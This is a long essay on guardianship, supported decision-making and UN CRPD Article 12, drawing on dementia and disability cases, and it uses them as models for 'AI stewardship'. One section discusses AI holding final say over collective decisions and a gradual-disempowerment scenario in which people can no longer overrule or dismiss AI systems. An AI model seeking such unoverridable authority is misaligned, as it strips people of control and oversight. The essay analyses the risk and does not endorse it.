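# Substitute and supported decision-making as models for AI stewardship

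## Guardianship, Article 12 and the question about AI

Substitute decision-making and supported decision-making are two legal approaches to adults who have trouble making decisions because of an intellectual disability, dementia, a brain injury or mental illness. Under substitute decision-making, someone else makes the legally effective decision for them. Under supported decision-making, the person makes the decision, and others help them understand, weigh, express or carry it out. Western law has relied on substitutes since antiquity. In 2006 the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The expert body that monitors it, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, argued in *General Comment No. 1* (2014) that Article 12 of the Convention obliges states to replace substitutes with support. A similar choice arises in discussions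 of advanced AI, which could make major decisions for humanity or help humanity make them.

### What guardianship does

Guardianship is the usual form of substitute decision-making. A court or other authority gives one person the power to decide for another adult, called the ward. Some US states call it conservatorship, especially when it covers only property. Many people now find the word "ward" stigmatising, though it remains common in law.

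*Beyond Guardianship*, a study by the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, describes the usual American procedure, though details vary from place to place. Someone who knows the adult well, often a parent, a grown child or a social worker, files a petition alleging incapacity. Relatives receive notice, most states provide a lawyer, and an expert evaluates the adult before a hearing. The judge must then find that the adult has a disabling condition and that it leaves them unable to manage their personal or financial affairs adequately. If so, the judge issues "letters of guardianship", which define the guardian's powers. The hearing can be very short if nobody objects.

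A ward may lose the right to marry, vote, drive or hold a job, and nobody else can exercise those rights on the ward's behalf. Other rights pass to the guardian, who may sign contracts, manage the ward's money, choose where the ward lives, consent to medical treatment and decide whom the ward sees. In many states, the guardian needs a specific court order for the most serious steps, such as committing the ward to an institution or consenting to sterilisation.

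How much a ward loses depends on the scope of the order. A plenary guardian takes over virtually all of these decisions, while a partial (or limited) guardian takes over only the ones the court thinks the ward cannot make. Someone who understands a doctor's explanation but forgets to pay bills might keep control of medical treatment and lose control of property. Legislatures in many US states have told judges to prefer partial guardianship, but the National Council on Disability cites several studies in which courts rarely limited a guardian's authority. Every state has a procedure for restoring a ward's rights, but wards rarely regain them.

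The council estimates that about 1.3 million Americans are affected, but the figure is rough because most states do not count their wards. Rates vary widely in Europe. *Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making* (Latimier, 2023) cites 32 people under guardianship per 100,000 inhabitants in Finland and 586 in Hungary. Impairment can hardly be eighteen times as common in Hungary, so law and custom must explain most of the gap.

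Critics of guardianship call it a "civil death", while its defenders, who have real cases in mind, describe it as protection. A lawyer at a public guardian's office asked the council's researchers what happens when someone who reads at the level of a seven-year-old signs a contract selling their house.

### From the Crown's care to a test for each decision

The Twelve Tables, the Roman code of about 450 BC, gave the relatives of a "mad" person power over that person and their money, largely to protect the family's assets. In England the power belonged to the Crown as *parens patriae*, "parent of the country", a history the Supreme Court of Canada traced in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986). *De Prerogativa Regis*, a text from the thirteenth or early fourteenth century, recognised and restricted the power but did not create it. On one theory, Edward I took the care of people of unsound mind away from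 feudal lords, who would otherwise have seized the land of any tenant unable to perform his duties. From the 1540s the Court of Wards and Liveries exercised the power, and after 1660 the Lord Chancellor did. Judges justified it by necessity, because somebody had to look after people who could not look after themselves, and said they would use it in the person's "best interest".

*Eve* also limited the power. A mother had asked for permission to have her adult daughter sterilised, in part to relieve her own anxiety about a possible pregnancy. The court refused, holding that the power exists only for the benefit of the protected person, and that no judge could safely conclude that an irreversible operation without a medical purpose would benefit that person.

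For most of this history, incapacity was all or nothing. Lewis (2015), in *Legal capacity in international human rights law*, distinguishes two older approaches. Under the status approach, a diagnosis was enough to remove a person's legal power to decide. Under the outcome approach, officials who thought a person had made a bad choice concluded that the person was unable to choose. Reformers in Canada and Australia began to loosen the system in the 1970s and 1980s by introducing partial guardianship and regular reviews, and they wanted guardians only as a last resort. Sweden abolished total guardianship in 1989.

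A functional test goes further and examines one decision at one time. In an example from Lewis, someone who can manage the purchase of a loaf of bread may be lost when it comes to buying an apartment. The Council of Europe recommended this approach in 1999, and England and Wales adopted a version of it in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under that Act everyone starts with a presumption of capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed, and an unwise decision is not enough by itself to show incapacity. The test then looks at four abilities:

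- understanding the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of each choice;
- retaining it, if only for a short time;
- using or weighing it in reaching a decision;
- communicating the decision by any means.

A person lacks capacity for the decision if one of these is missing because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Someone else may then decide in the person's best interests, after considering, among other things, the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. So the Act already contains a good deal of support, and it gives the person's own wishes some weight even after they are found to lack capacity. But at that point someone else makes the final decision.

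A group of Canadian disability organisations had rejected that whole sequence more than a decade earlier. In 1992 they formed the Coalition on Alternatives to Guardianship and claimed that everyone has a right to decide with the help of people they have chosen. They rejected any test of competence that could lead to a substitute being appointed. As Latimier recounts it, they argued that most people rely on family, friends and advisers when making decisions, so needing others' help is a poor reason to take a decision away from someone. The coalition compared support to a ramp, since the remedy for stairs that exclude a wheelchair user is to change the building.

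A 1996 Manitoba statute recognised supported decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities and kept substitute decision-makers as a last resort. British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996), in force since 2000, was one of the world's first legal regimes for supported decision-making, according to the Canadian Centre for Elder Law's *Understanding the Lived Experience of Supported Decision Making*. The Act lets an adult appoint a representative even if the adult is incapable of making a contract. Relevant factors include whether the adult expresses a desire for a representative, can show preferences, and has a trusting relationship with the proposed representative. The adult may authorise the representative to help with decisions or to make them, so a single agreement can make the same person both a supporter and a substitute.

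### The five paragraphs of Article 12

Governments negotiated the Convention between 2002 and 2006, with disabled people's organisations in the room to a degree unusual for a UN treaty. In plain words, the five paragraphs of Article 12 come to this:

1. Disabled people are persons before the law everywhere.
2. They have legal capacity equal to that of others in every part of life.
3. States must give them access to the support they may need in using it.
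4. States must provide safeguards against abuse. Any measure affecting legal capacity has to respect the person's rights, will and preferences, avoid conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review.
5. States must secure equal rights to own and inherit property, control one's own money and obtain credit, and must protect disabled people from arbitrary loss of property.

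The meaning of the second paragraph depends largely on the term "legal capacity", which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes sharply from mental capacity. Mental capacity means a person's decision-making skills, which vary with the person, the decision and the circumstances. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and duties and the power to exercise them with legal effect. If a woman wants to sell a flat she owns, her mental capacity affects how well she follows an explanation of the price and terms, and it may improve if somebody explains more slowly. Her legal capacity determines whether her signature transfers the flat.

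Under guardianship law, a person whose mental capacity is judged too poor loses her legal capacity. The functional test applies the same rule to one decision at a time. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads Article 12 to mean that no deficit in mental capacity, real or perceived, can justify taking legal capacity away.

Not all the negotiators shared that reading. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, describe how some states accepted that disabled people could always hold rights but wanted to be able to limit their power to act on them. Under such a limit, the woman in the example would keep her flat but could not sell it. At the final session in 2006, a footnote that nobody had discussed appeared in the draft. It limited "legal capacity" in the Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts to the capacity to hold rights. The negotiators removed it after heated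 argument.

The negotiators argued longest about substitute decision-making. Canada proposed a text under which an independent authority could find a person unable to exercise legal capacity even with support, and then appoint a representative to exercise it for them. Many states liked this. The International Disability Caucus, the alliance of disability organisations at the talks, opposed any wording that would legitimise guardianship. In January 2006 the chair asked the caucus whether there were really no extreme cases that called for a guardian. Its representative answered that support ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The chair then asked whether 100 per cent support was not simply substitute decision-making. The representative replied that a need for 100 per cent would become 99 per cent, then 98, and so on. That may be true of someone who gains skill and confidence over time, but it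 is hard to see how it applies to a person in a permanent coma.

The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving the matter open, as Canada had suggested. A group of states wrote what became the fourth paragraph of Article 12, which mixed safeguards meant for guardianship with safeguards meant for support. Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who took part, likened the result to a periscope in which each delegation could see what it wanted. Article 12 therefore neither expressly permits nor forbids substitute decision-making, and the terms "substituted" and "supported" decision-making appear nowhere in the Convention, as the Irish National Disability Authority's *Realising Article 12 of the UN Convention* points out. Series and Nilsson call this ambiguity "the price of agreement", because it allowed governments that could not imagine abolishing guardianship to sign. At least 14 states have lodged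 reservations or declarations on Article 12, and some of them, including Canada, Australia and Norway, have stated that they understand it to allow substitute decision-making.

### General Comment No. 1

In 2014 the committee tried to settle the matter in General Comment No. 1. The committee told states to replace substitute decision-making regimes with supported decision-making, and said that running the two side by side does not comply with Article 12. It defined substitute decision-making regimes by three features: they remove a person's legal capacity, even if only for one decision; someone other than that person can appoint the substitute, even against the person's will; and the substitute acts on what others believe to be the person's objective best interests. This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of substitute decision-making, which covers anyone who decides in another's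 place by whatever standard. For example, a guardian who followed the ward's own wishes would not fit the third feature.

The comment carries legal weight but does not bind governments or courts. The National Disability Authority notes that lawyers generally regard a UN treaty committee's guidance as the most authoritative reading of its treaty, but Ireland's High Court held in 2001 that another UN committee's views were not binding. States can disagree with the comment and remain parties to the Convention, and many do. Series and Nilsson wrote in 2018 that no state had entirely abolished substitute decision-making. Lawyers, psychiatrists and disabled people still dispute whether any should.

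### Two roles for an AI

AI stewardship is an arrangement in which AI systems have the final say over major collective decisions, for people's good. Nobody has set one up on the scale of a country. People might choose it because they had come to trust the systems' judgment more than their own, or they might drift into it without ever making a choice.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which ends with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power. The paper argues that large institutions serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy,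 and firms and governments cannot function without human labour and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, since economic power brings political and cultural influence.

Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous and may grow richer while their influence over the economy shrinks. People would then be something like comfortable wards of a competent guardian.

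This argument is about incentives and depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups it with several others that assume uninterrupted AI progress and a gradual loss of human power. Gradual disempowerment also differs from AI stewardship, because it can happen under systems that serve nobody's good, whereas a steward by definition acts for people's benefit. People would still be disempowered under a benevolent steward if they could neither overrule nor dismiss it.

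Guardianship law separates a guardian from a supporter by whose act makes a decision effective, and the same distinction can be applied to AI. If several countries share a river and must divide its water during a drought, an AI could serve as decider or supporter. As decider, it sets the shares, and they take effect. As supporter, it models the flow, explains to farmers and ministers what each division would mean for them, finds out what they want and drafts an agreement, but nothing changes until the governments sign. The AI might use the same data and recommend the same shares in either role, but only as decider does its own act put them into effect.

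A signature can be a formality, though. If the ministers cannot follow the model and have approved every earlier draft without changes, the AI is a supporter in name only. The chair's question from 2006 then applies to it, because it is unclear who is deciding when support reaches 100 per cent.

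## Three standards for deciding on another person's behalf

Most guardians and courts deciding for someone else have used one of two standards, best interests or substituted judgment. In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities proposed a third, the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

Under the best-interests standard, the substitute chooses what is best for the person. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), defined this as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), the usual test in medicine is what a reasonable person would prefer in the patient's circumstances.

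Under substituted judgment, the substitute tries to make the decision the person would have made in the present circumstances if able to decide. The substitute gives the person's own good only as much weight as the person would have given it.

Best interpretation applies when serious efforts to establish someone's will and preferences have failed. The committee barely explained the phrase. *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* (Skowron, 2019) traces it to a Canadian disability organisation. The organisation had argued that nobody can always be certain what another person wants, but that some interpretations are better than others. On a common reading, the interpreter uses everything the person says, does and has valued to reach the most plausible account of what they want.

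### A vegetarian who reaches for meat

Suppose a woman refused meat for fifty years because she thought it was wrong to kill animals for food. She now has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. She no longer remembers being a vegetarian, and at lunch she reaches for the chicken on her neighbour's plate. She left no instructions. Should the staff serve her chicken?

If the staff follow the best-interests standard, they will consider her health and enjoyment, including whether she eats enough, whether she would eat better with meat, and how upset she becomes when they take it away. A dietician and an attentive nurse could find this out without knowing anything about her past. Residents of nursing homes also tend to do better when they have some control over their lives, a finding that *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* applies to the choice of lunch. So the staff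 would probably serve the chicken. They might decide otherwise if they thought living by her principles was itself good for her, whether or not she remembers them.

Substituted judgment requires knowing the person's history. The staff would ask her family why she gave up meat, whether she made exceptions when she was ill or abroad, and what she said about other people with dementia. Her reasons matter a great deal. In *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, the philosopher Davies explains that he avoids meat because he thinks animals have rights, and that eating it would still be wrong if he changed his mind. A woman who thought like that would have told the staff to refuse her the chicken. A woman who had avoided meat because of her cholesterol would more likely have told them to let her eat it.

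Under the best-interpretation standard, the staff first have to find out what she wants now. Reaching out once is poor evidence, because she may be hungry, like the smell, or be copying her neighbour. They could offer her a vegetarian sausage beside a real one at several meals and watch what she does. If she keeps choosing the meat with obvious pleasure, they know her present preference and would struggle to justify a refusal. If she takes whatever is nearest, her fifty years as a vegetarian are the best evidence they have. The psychiatrist George Szmukler's distinction between a person's settled will and passing preferences might favour the vegetarian meal even if she clearly prefers the meat.

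Vegetarian for Life's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024) describes a similar case in Sweden. Oscar, a vegan activist with Alzheimer's disease, tasted meatballs by chance in a care facility and refused vegetables from then on. His wife wanted the staff to keep serving him vegan meals, but a Swedish ethics committee decided in favour of serving him meat. Oscar's refusal made his wife's position harder to defend, because the staff could no longer honour his old commitment simply by cooking him a good vegan dinner.

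### Why a directive comes first

People can try to settle such questions in advance. Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* suggests a written statement asking carers to consider mock meat if the writer seems to want real meat and their capacity is in doubt.

Funer and Hempeler set out the order of priority widely accepted in medical ethics. If the patient has stated a preference about the treatment, ideally in an advance directive, the surrogate follows it. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, based on the patient's values, earlier choices and remarks on related subjects. If the patient was never competent, or nobody knows enough about them, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

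One argument for this order is that a directive records a preference the patient actually formed, whereas surrogates have to guess, and they guess wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. Buchanan and Brock thought this argument missed the main point. They called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement carries out an act instead of describing one, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. When a man leaves his house to his niece in a valid will, the court treats the will as giving her the house, not as a clue to what he would have liked. Similarly, a directive refusing a ventilator is itself a refusal. Even a perfectly accurate prediction that the patient would have refused lacks this authority, because the patient never made the choice.

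The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also favours advance planning. An advance directive normally takes effect when doctors find that the patient lacks capacity. The committee instead wants the person writing the directive to decide when it starts and stops applying, to state this in the text, and not to make it depend on an assessment of mental capacity.

Surrogates often have no usable directive. Many patients never write one, and those who do may leave instructions too vague for the decision at hand. It therefore matters a great deal how well substituted judgment works without a directive.

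### People who were never able to decide

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and lived in a state institution in Massachusetts when doctors diagnosed him with leukaemia in April 1976. He had an IQ of 10 and a mental age of about three. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 per cent chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, but nobody could have explained its side effects to him. *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977) records that the institution's superintendent and a staff lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian. The judge decided that Saikewicz would be better off without treatment. The state's highest court affirmed the decision in July, and Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September, apparently without pain.

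The higher court published its reasons in 1977. As the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1979) later summarised them, people who cannot decide have the same right as anyone else to decline life-prolonging treatment, and courts give effect to that right through substituted judgment. The judges therefore had to work out what Saikewicz himself would have chosen, although he had never been able to make such a choice.

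The judges imagined a competent Saikewicz who took his own present and future incompetence into account. This person is hard to make sense of. He would have to understand chemotherapy to choose, but that understanding would remove what made it so frightening for the real Saikewicz, and he might well accept it, as most patients did. The judges had no record of Saikewicz's views on medicine or death, so they relied on the pain, the fear and the odds of remission. A judge applying best interests would have weighed the same things. The opinion later uses the words "best interest", although the court had rejected that test.

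Still, the court had a serious reason for avoiding the best-interests standard, since it did not want a disabled man to have fewer rights against unwanted treatment than other patients. Massachusetts courts have kept substituted judgment. The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014) explains that a judge may not authorise sterilisation, antipsychotic drugs or chemotherapy merely because the treatment would benefit the patient. The patient has a right to a full hearing and a lawyer.

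Under the usual medical order of priority, Saikewicz's case would go straight to the best interests standard, but that can also overlook his own preferences. A man who never understood chemotherapy may still hate needles, or be calm only with a familiar nurse. Donnelly (2016), in *Best interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, points out that people with impaired capacity can still have preferences and values that others can recognise. A substitute decision-maker can use these facts about the real man without imagining what he would want if he were competent.

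### People who have changed

A substitute deciding for someone with dementia may know a great deal about what the person used to want, but has to judge whether those earlier wishes still count. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that they do. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells his main example. Margo has advanced Alzheimer's disease and does not remember her caretakers' names, but she reads, paints and listens to the same songs again and again. A medical observer called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, years earlier, she had said she would not want treatment to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and that she now has a curable illness.

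Dworkin thought that Margo's earlier decision should govern. He separated experiential interests, such as enjoying a song or a piece of cake, from critical interests, which concern the success of a life as a whole and which he thought mattered more. He also thought autonomy deserves respect because it lets people live by their own character and convictions. Respect for choice cannot rest only on the idea that people know their own good, since people let others smoke even though smoking is bad for them. Living by one's own convictions takes a coherent sense of self, which severe dementia can destroy. Since Margo can no longer make new choices of that kind, respecting her autonomy means respecting the choices she made while she could. Dworkin called this "precedent autonomy", and it would rule out serving chicken to the vegetarian.

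The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that critical interests should not always take priority. In Davies's account, she imagined someone who valued physical pain for religious or philosophical reasons and saw painkillers as inauthentic. Few people would withhold painkillers if that person later had dementia, had forgotten these beliefs, and was frightened and in pain.

Dresser's example had convinced Davies, who thought the same reasoning required doctors to save the life of a contented patient like Margo. A campaign on behalf of vegetarians in care homes then made him hesitate. He noticed that withholding painkillers hurts the patient, whereas a vegan meal usually does no harm, though he conceded that it could if the patient will eat only meat. He also wondered whether a moral commitment has a stronger claim than a view about which kind of life suits oneself, but suspected that he might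 just be favouring commitments he shared.

Defenders of the earlier self deny that the patient has changed her mind. *New VSED Advance Directive* concerns people who have instructed carers to stop offering them food and drink in late dementia. If such a patient reaches for food, she has not revoked the directive, because she does not understand what she would be revoking. Nor has she formed a new view about living with advanced dementia. By the same reasoning, the vegetarian has not concluded that killing chickens is acceptable. This is right, but it does not answer Dresser, because the patient in pain has not changed her values either, and her carers should still relieve the pain.

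Much therefore depends on whether someone with dementia can still value things, not just want them. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many can. One patient she described could not name the day of the week or find the bathroom, but volunteered for research to help "her fellow man". Karin Jongsma, an ethicist, objected that people with dementia do not choose what they forget, so the values they have left should not override the ones they chose. Sergeant answered that nobody chooses most of their values, which come from parents, schooling and chance meetings. He imagined Carl, a teacher who refuses life-extending care if he develops severe dementia, because he remembers his grandmother's decline. A car crash wipes out that memory, and when Carl's doctor reminds him of his old wishes, he no longer shares them. Carl did not choose to forget, but his doctor should surely follow his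 new preference.

Carl's case is persuasive partly because he can hear about his old view and reject it, which a person with advanced dementia usually cannot do. The vegetarian's hand on the plate shows at most that she wants chicken. That gives her carers a reason to think about her comfort, but it is weak evidence that she has new values.

### How English law combines the standards

English law takes account of both the person's good and the person's own outlook. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, in particular written statements made while the person had capacity. The decision-maker must also involve the person as far as practicable and consult those who care for them. The government's notes to the Act describe best interests as an objective test, distinguish it from substituted judgment, and give none of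 the listed factors priority.

The UK Supreme Court first considered the Act in 2013, in the case of David James. James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent months in critical care, dependent on a ventilator. His hospital wanted permission to withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His doctors were unanimous, but his family thought he would want to fight on, as he had fought cancer. The trial judge refused permission. The Court of Appeal granted it after James had deteriorated sharply, and he died ten days later.

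In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, Hale (2013) held for a unanimous court that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's own point of view, and rejected one appeal judge's approach of asking what a reasonable patient would want. She likewise held that "recovery" meant a return to a quality of life that James himself would find worthwhile, even if he did not regain good health. But she added that his wishes need not prevail, and she upheld the Court of Appeal's order because his condition had become so much worse. The evidence about his wishes would not have settled the case anyway, because the lawyers could agree only that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless.

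Hale described the test as best interests with a strong element of substituted judgment. For example, she said it cannot be in a patient's best interests to receive food he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available. This is less helpful in the vegetarian's case, because her present tastes favour the chicken but her past convictions rule it out, and section 4 requires her carers to consider both but does not rank them.

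Donnelly thinks the Act's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how much weight a person's wishes and feelings should carry. She considers the duty to take account of them close in substance to what Article 12 requires, and she prefers the Act's wording because it recognises emotion. But judges have applied the duty unevenly. Manuela Sykes, who was 89 and had dementia, wanted to go back to the flat where she had lived for sixty years. The council, an independent psychiatrist, her nieces and her religious adviser all thought, on balance, that she should stay in care. The judge gave her a month's trial at home, although he thought it quite likely to fail. In another case, the Court of Appeal approved the confinement of a man known as RB, who had consistently asked to live in the community, because it would stop him from seriously injuring himself. The greater danger to RB may explain part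 of the difference, but it doesn't explain why, as Donnelly complains, the court did not try to find a workable alternative.

Donnelly wants Parliament to give a person's wishes and feelings more weight and to replace the phrase "best interests" with the language of rights. She argues that judges who use the phrase will keep falling back on its old, objective meaning. She would still let courts depart from the person's wishes in a limited number of cases, provided they admit that they are deciding for the person.

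### The committee's definition and its correction

The UN committee rejects this compromise. Paragraph 21 of its General Comment says that the best interests principle does not comply with Article 12 for adults, and that best interpretation must replace it. Paragraph 27 defines the regimes that states must abolish by three features: loss of legal capacity, a substitute decision-maker whom others can impose, and decisions based on objective best interests.

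In the 2014 text, the committee joined the three features with "and", so a regime apparently had to have all of them to meet the definition. When a Massachusetts judge orders antipsychotic drugs for an unwilling patient after finding that the patient, if competent, would have consented, the patient has lost the power to decide and did not choose the judge. But the judge is applying substituted judgment, so the third feature is missing, and on a literal reading the arrangement falls outside the definition.

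The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities closed this gap in January 2018, when its *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) replaced "and" with "or", so that any one feature is now enough. A decision-maker imposed on someone therefore falls under the definition, even if they faithfully follow that person's own values. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, the new wording covers a much wider group of laws but is what the committee had meant all along. The committee has not softened its position since. In recommendations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it told a government to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making".

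Someone can still choose a representative in advance, keep full legal capacity and have the representative follow their wishes, since none of the three features is present. An unconscious patient who never chose anyone is a harder case. Paragraph 21 calls for a best interpretation of what the patient wants, but somebody has to make that interpretation and act on it, and that person may be chosen by a court rather than by the patient. The committee would presumably call this person a supporter, but they are a substitute in the ordinary sense, because it is their decision that takes effect.

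### Why the best interpretation may not be the truest

Donnelly objects to best interpretation for this reason. She accepts that it works for simple matters, since carers can reasonably presume that most people want to be warm, comfortable and well fed. For harder decisions, there may be no evidence of what the person wants. She cites the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound impairments. When Sesha is ill, neither her mother nor her long-time carer can tell what hurts. An official who says what such a person "wants" exercises power while appearing only to report a fact, and the person cannot contradict them.

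Skowron thinks this criticism rests on a mistaken assumption, shared by many of the committee's supporters, that the best interpretation is the one that most accurately describes what the person already wants. But people often form their wishes while talking to others. In one of his examples, a man is unsure what to eat. His friend remarks that they have not had fish for a long time, and the man decides that fish would be perfect. He formed this desire in response to the remark, and need not have had a hidden desire for fish before it.

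Interpreters can do harm by influencing the preferences they report. Skowron describes a carer who asks "are you really sure?" whenever a woman tries to do something for herself, and never asks when she does as the carer prefers. After some years, she may stop wanting independence. The carer's report that she does not want it would then be accurate, and anyone who judges interpretations by accuracy alone would have to approve of it. Another interpreter might describe options she had never heard of, giving her the chance to want something new, and could end up with an equally accurate account of her preferences.

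Skowron concludes that the word "best" must apply to the process of interpretation as well as its result. Interpreters should be accurate and should also respect the Convention's other rights, including freedom from abuse and access to information. They may start by presuming that a person wants what those rights protect, such as a chance of paid work, as long as the person gets an opportunity to show otherwise. Ideas about what is good for someone can shape the conversation but not determine its outcome. If a man has stopped eating, his supporter may raise the subject and argue with him, but may not declare that, whatever he says or does, he "really" wants to eat.

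This answers part of Donnelly's objection, because an interpreter who admits to influencing someone can no longer claim to be merely reporting a fact. It helps less in Sesha's case, since she may be unable to correct a wrong presumption, and Skowron accepts that interpretation is least reliable when communication is hardest. Oscar may well have wanted meatballs, but he began to want them after someone let him taste one. His carers therefore also had to consider their own part in the change and whether he had been offered any vegan food he might have liked as much.

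## How supported decision-making works and what the law provides

Suppose Daniel, who is thirty and has an intellectual disability, wants to move out of his parents' house. He has found a one-bedroom flat to rent near the garage where he works. If he had a guardian with power over where he lives, the guardian would accept or refuse the lease, using one of the standards just described. With supported decision-making, Daniel accepts or refuses it himself, and he asks his aunt Ruth to help him decide.

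### Helping someone sign a lease

Ruth starts by finding out what help Daniel wants. He may want her to read the contract with him and work out whether he can afford the rent, but prefer to choose the flat on his own. She can offer help he hasn't thought of, such as coming to a second viewing, but his asking about rent does not give her permission to manage his friendships. He may also want no help. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities notes that some disabled people want the law to recognise their decisions but do not want support.

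Section 14 of the Irish statute, as printed in the Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), gives a "decision-making assistant" five duties: to help the person obtain relevant information, to explain it to them, to find out what they want and help them communicate it, to help them make and express the decision, and to try to get it carried out.

So Ruth gets a copy of the lease, asks the landlord about heating bills and looks up the buses. Then she explains what she has found in plain language, so "The tenant is liable for dilapidations" becomes "if you break something, you pay to fix it". She might lay out Daniel's monthly wage in play money and take away the part that would go on rent. She can skip details that don't matter to him, since most tenants would struggle with a forty-page contract, but she must not leave something out because it would change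 his mind. If she knows the last tenant left because of damp, and keeps quiet because she wants Daniel out of her sister's house, she has deceived him, which the committee treats as a sign of undue influence.

Under the original 2015 Irish text, printed in the Irish Statute Book, assistants were to "advise" the person by explaining the information. The current text uses "assist" instead. The change is small, but advice often includes a recommendation, which isn't necessary for explaining information.

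Support most easily turns into control when Ruth helps Daniel weigh his options. She can ask what he likes about living at home, go through what he would gain and lose, and suggest that he try a weekend alone in her flat. She can also tell him that she thinks the move is a bad idea. Friends often do this, and if she hides her opinion, she may steer him without his noticing. But she should make clear that it is only her opinion, give him time to disagree, and keep helping if he does. The committee says that protection against undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes", so Daniel may rent a flat that costs slightly too much, as plenty of people do.

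Daniel then has to tell the landlord his decision. If he speaks clearly, Ruth need only sit beside him. If he uses signs that only his family understands, she can interpret, and the landlord has to rely on her. She may put Daniel's answer into clearer words, but she may not answer a question he has not answered. If the landlord has doubts, someone else who knows Daniel's signs can ask Daniel the same question.

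Once Daniel has signed, Ruth can help him set up the rent payments and get the keys from the landlord, but she does not become the tenant or guarantee the rent. The landlord has to treat Daniel's signature like anyone else's. Legal capacity includes duties, so the landlord can also sue Daniel if he stops paying. If the law let Daniel cancel any lease he regretted, few landlords would offer him one.

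Ruth should also try to help Daniel rely on her less. According to paragraph 24 of the General Comment, support should build people's confidence and skills so that they can manage with less of it later, if they wish. States must also train people who receive support so that they can judge when they need less. When the lease comes up for renewal, Daniel may check the rent himself and ask Ruth only about new clauses.

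### Support for people whose abilities are declining

Someone with Alzheimer's disease will probably need more help each year, however good the support is. *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy* (Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, 2022) defends a procedure designed with such people in mind. The person first says which areas of life they want help with, then says what kind of help they want, and finally makes an agreement with one or more supporters.

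The original proposal for the procedure used the example of Jack, an oncologist with mild cognitive impairment whose doctor expects him to have dementia within three or four years. Jack is a widower with no children and is estranged from his siblings, but he has many close friends. He wants help with planning his estate and moving to a retirement community. His friends offer to come to meetings, write summaries and explain the facts again when he has to decide. Jack prefers Yolanda's help with money and Michael's with housing, and they all put this in an agreement. As his memory gets worse, they revise the agreement with advice from his doctors, adding help only where he has begun to struggle.

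Jack can easily make such an agreement now, but many people start later. Peterson and his co-authors argued that choosing a trusted helper takes less ability than making the complex decisions the helper will assist with. On similar reasoning, American law already allows some patients who cannot decide about treatment to name a surrogate. But the three authors did not specify how little ability is enough.

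Critics doubted that the agreement was necessary. Nina Kohn, a law professor, pointed out that little evidence shows that formal agreements help people get what they want. Peterson and colleagues accepted this, and explained that they had meant an explicit agreement, which need not be a legal document. They compared it to a promise. Jack and Yolanda would both know what they had agreed to, and they could tell a bank clerk or a doctor about it.

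Some families also use a "life vision", a set of broad goals that guides everyday decisions. In research on adults with intellectual disabilities, Christine Bigby and colleagues found that relatives may write most of it. Leslie Francis, a philosopher and lawyer, asked whether such a vision belongs to the person or expresses what the supporters would like the person to be. Peterson and colleagues reply that people with Alzheimer's disease have usually formed their goals decades earlier, so supporters only have to preserve those goals. This helps make the vision the person's own, but Peterson and colleagues admit that it brings back the conflict between earlier and later selves that Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about. For example, Jack may one day want to stay in his own house, whatever he told Michael before.

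A person with dementia may eventually be unable to decide even with his friends' help. *A Real Bucket of Worms* (Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues, 2019) draws on the views of people with dementia and their relatives to describe a spectrum of support that changes as the illness advances, until support no longer works. Peterson and his co-authors would then let someone else decide. They want to keep guardianship as a last resort, a position the UN committee rejects.

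### The committee's nine conditions

Paragraph 29 of the General Comment lists what every system of supported decision-making should include. In plain words, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires that:

- (a) everyone can get support, including people who need a great deal of it;
- (b) all support follows the person's will and preferences, and not other people's view of their best interests;
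- (c) people can get support however they communicate, even if very few others understand them;
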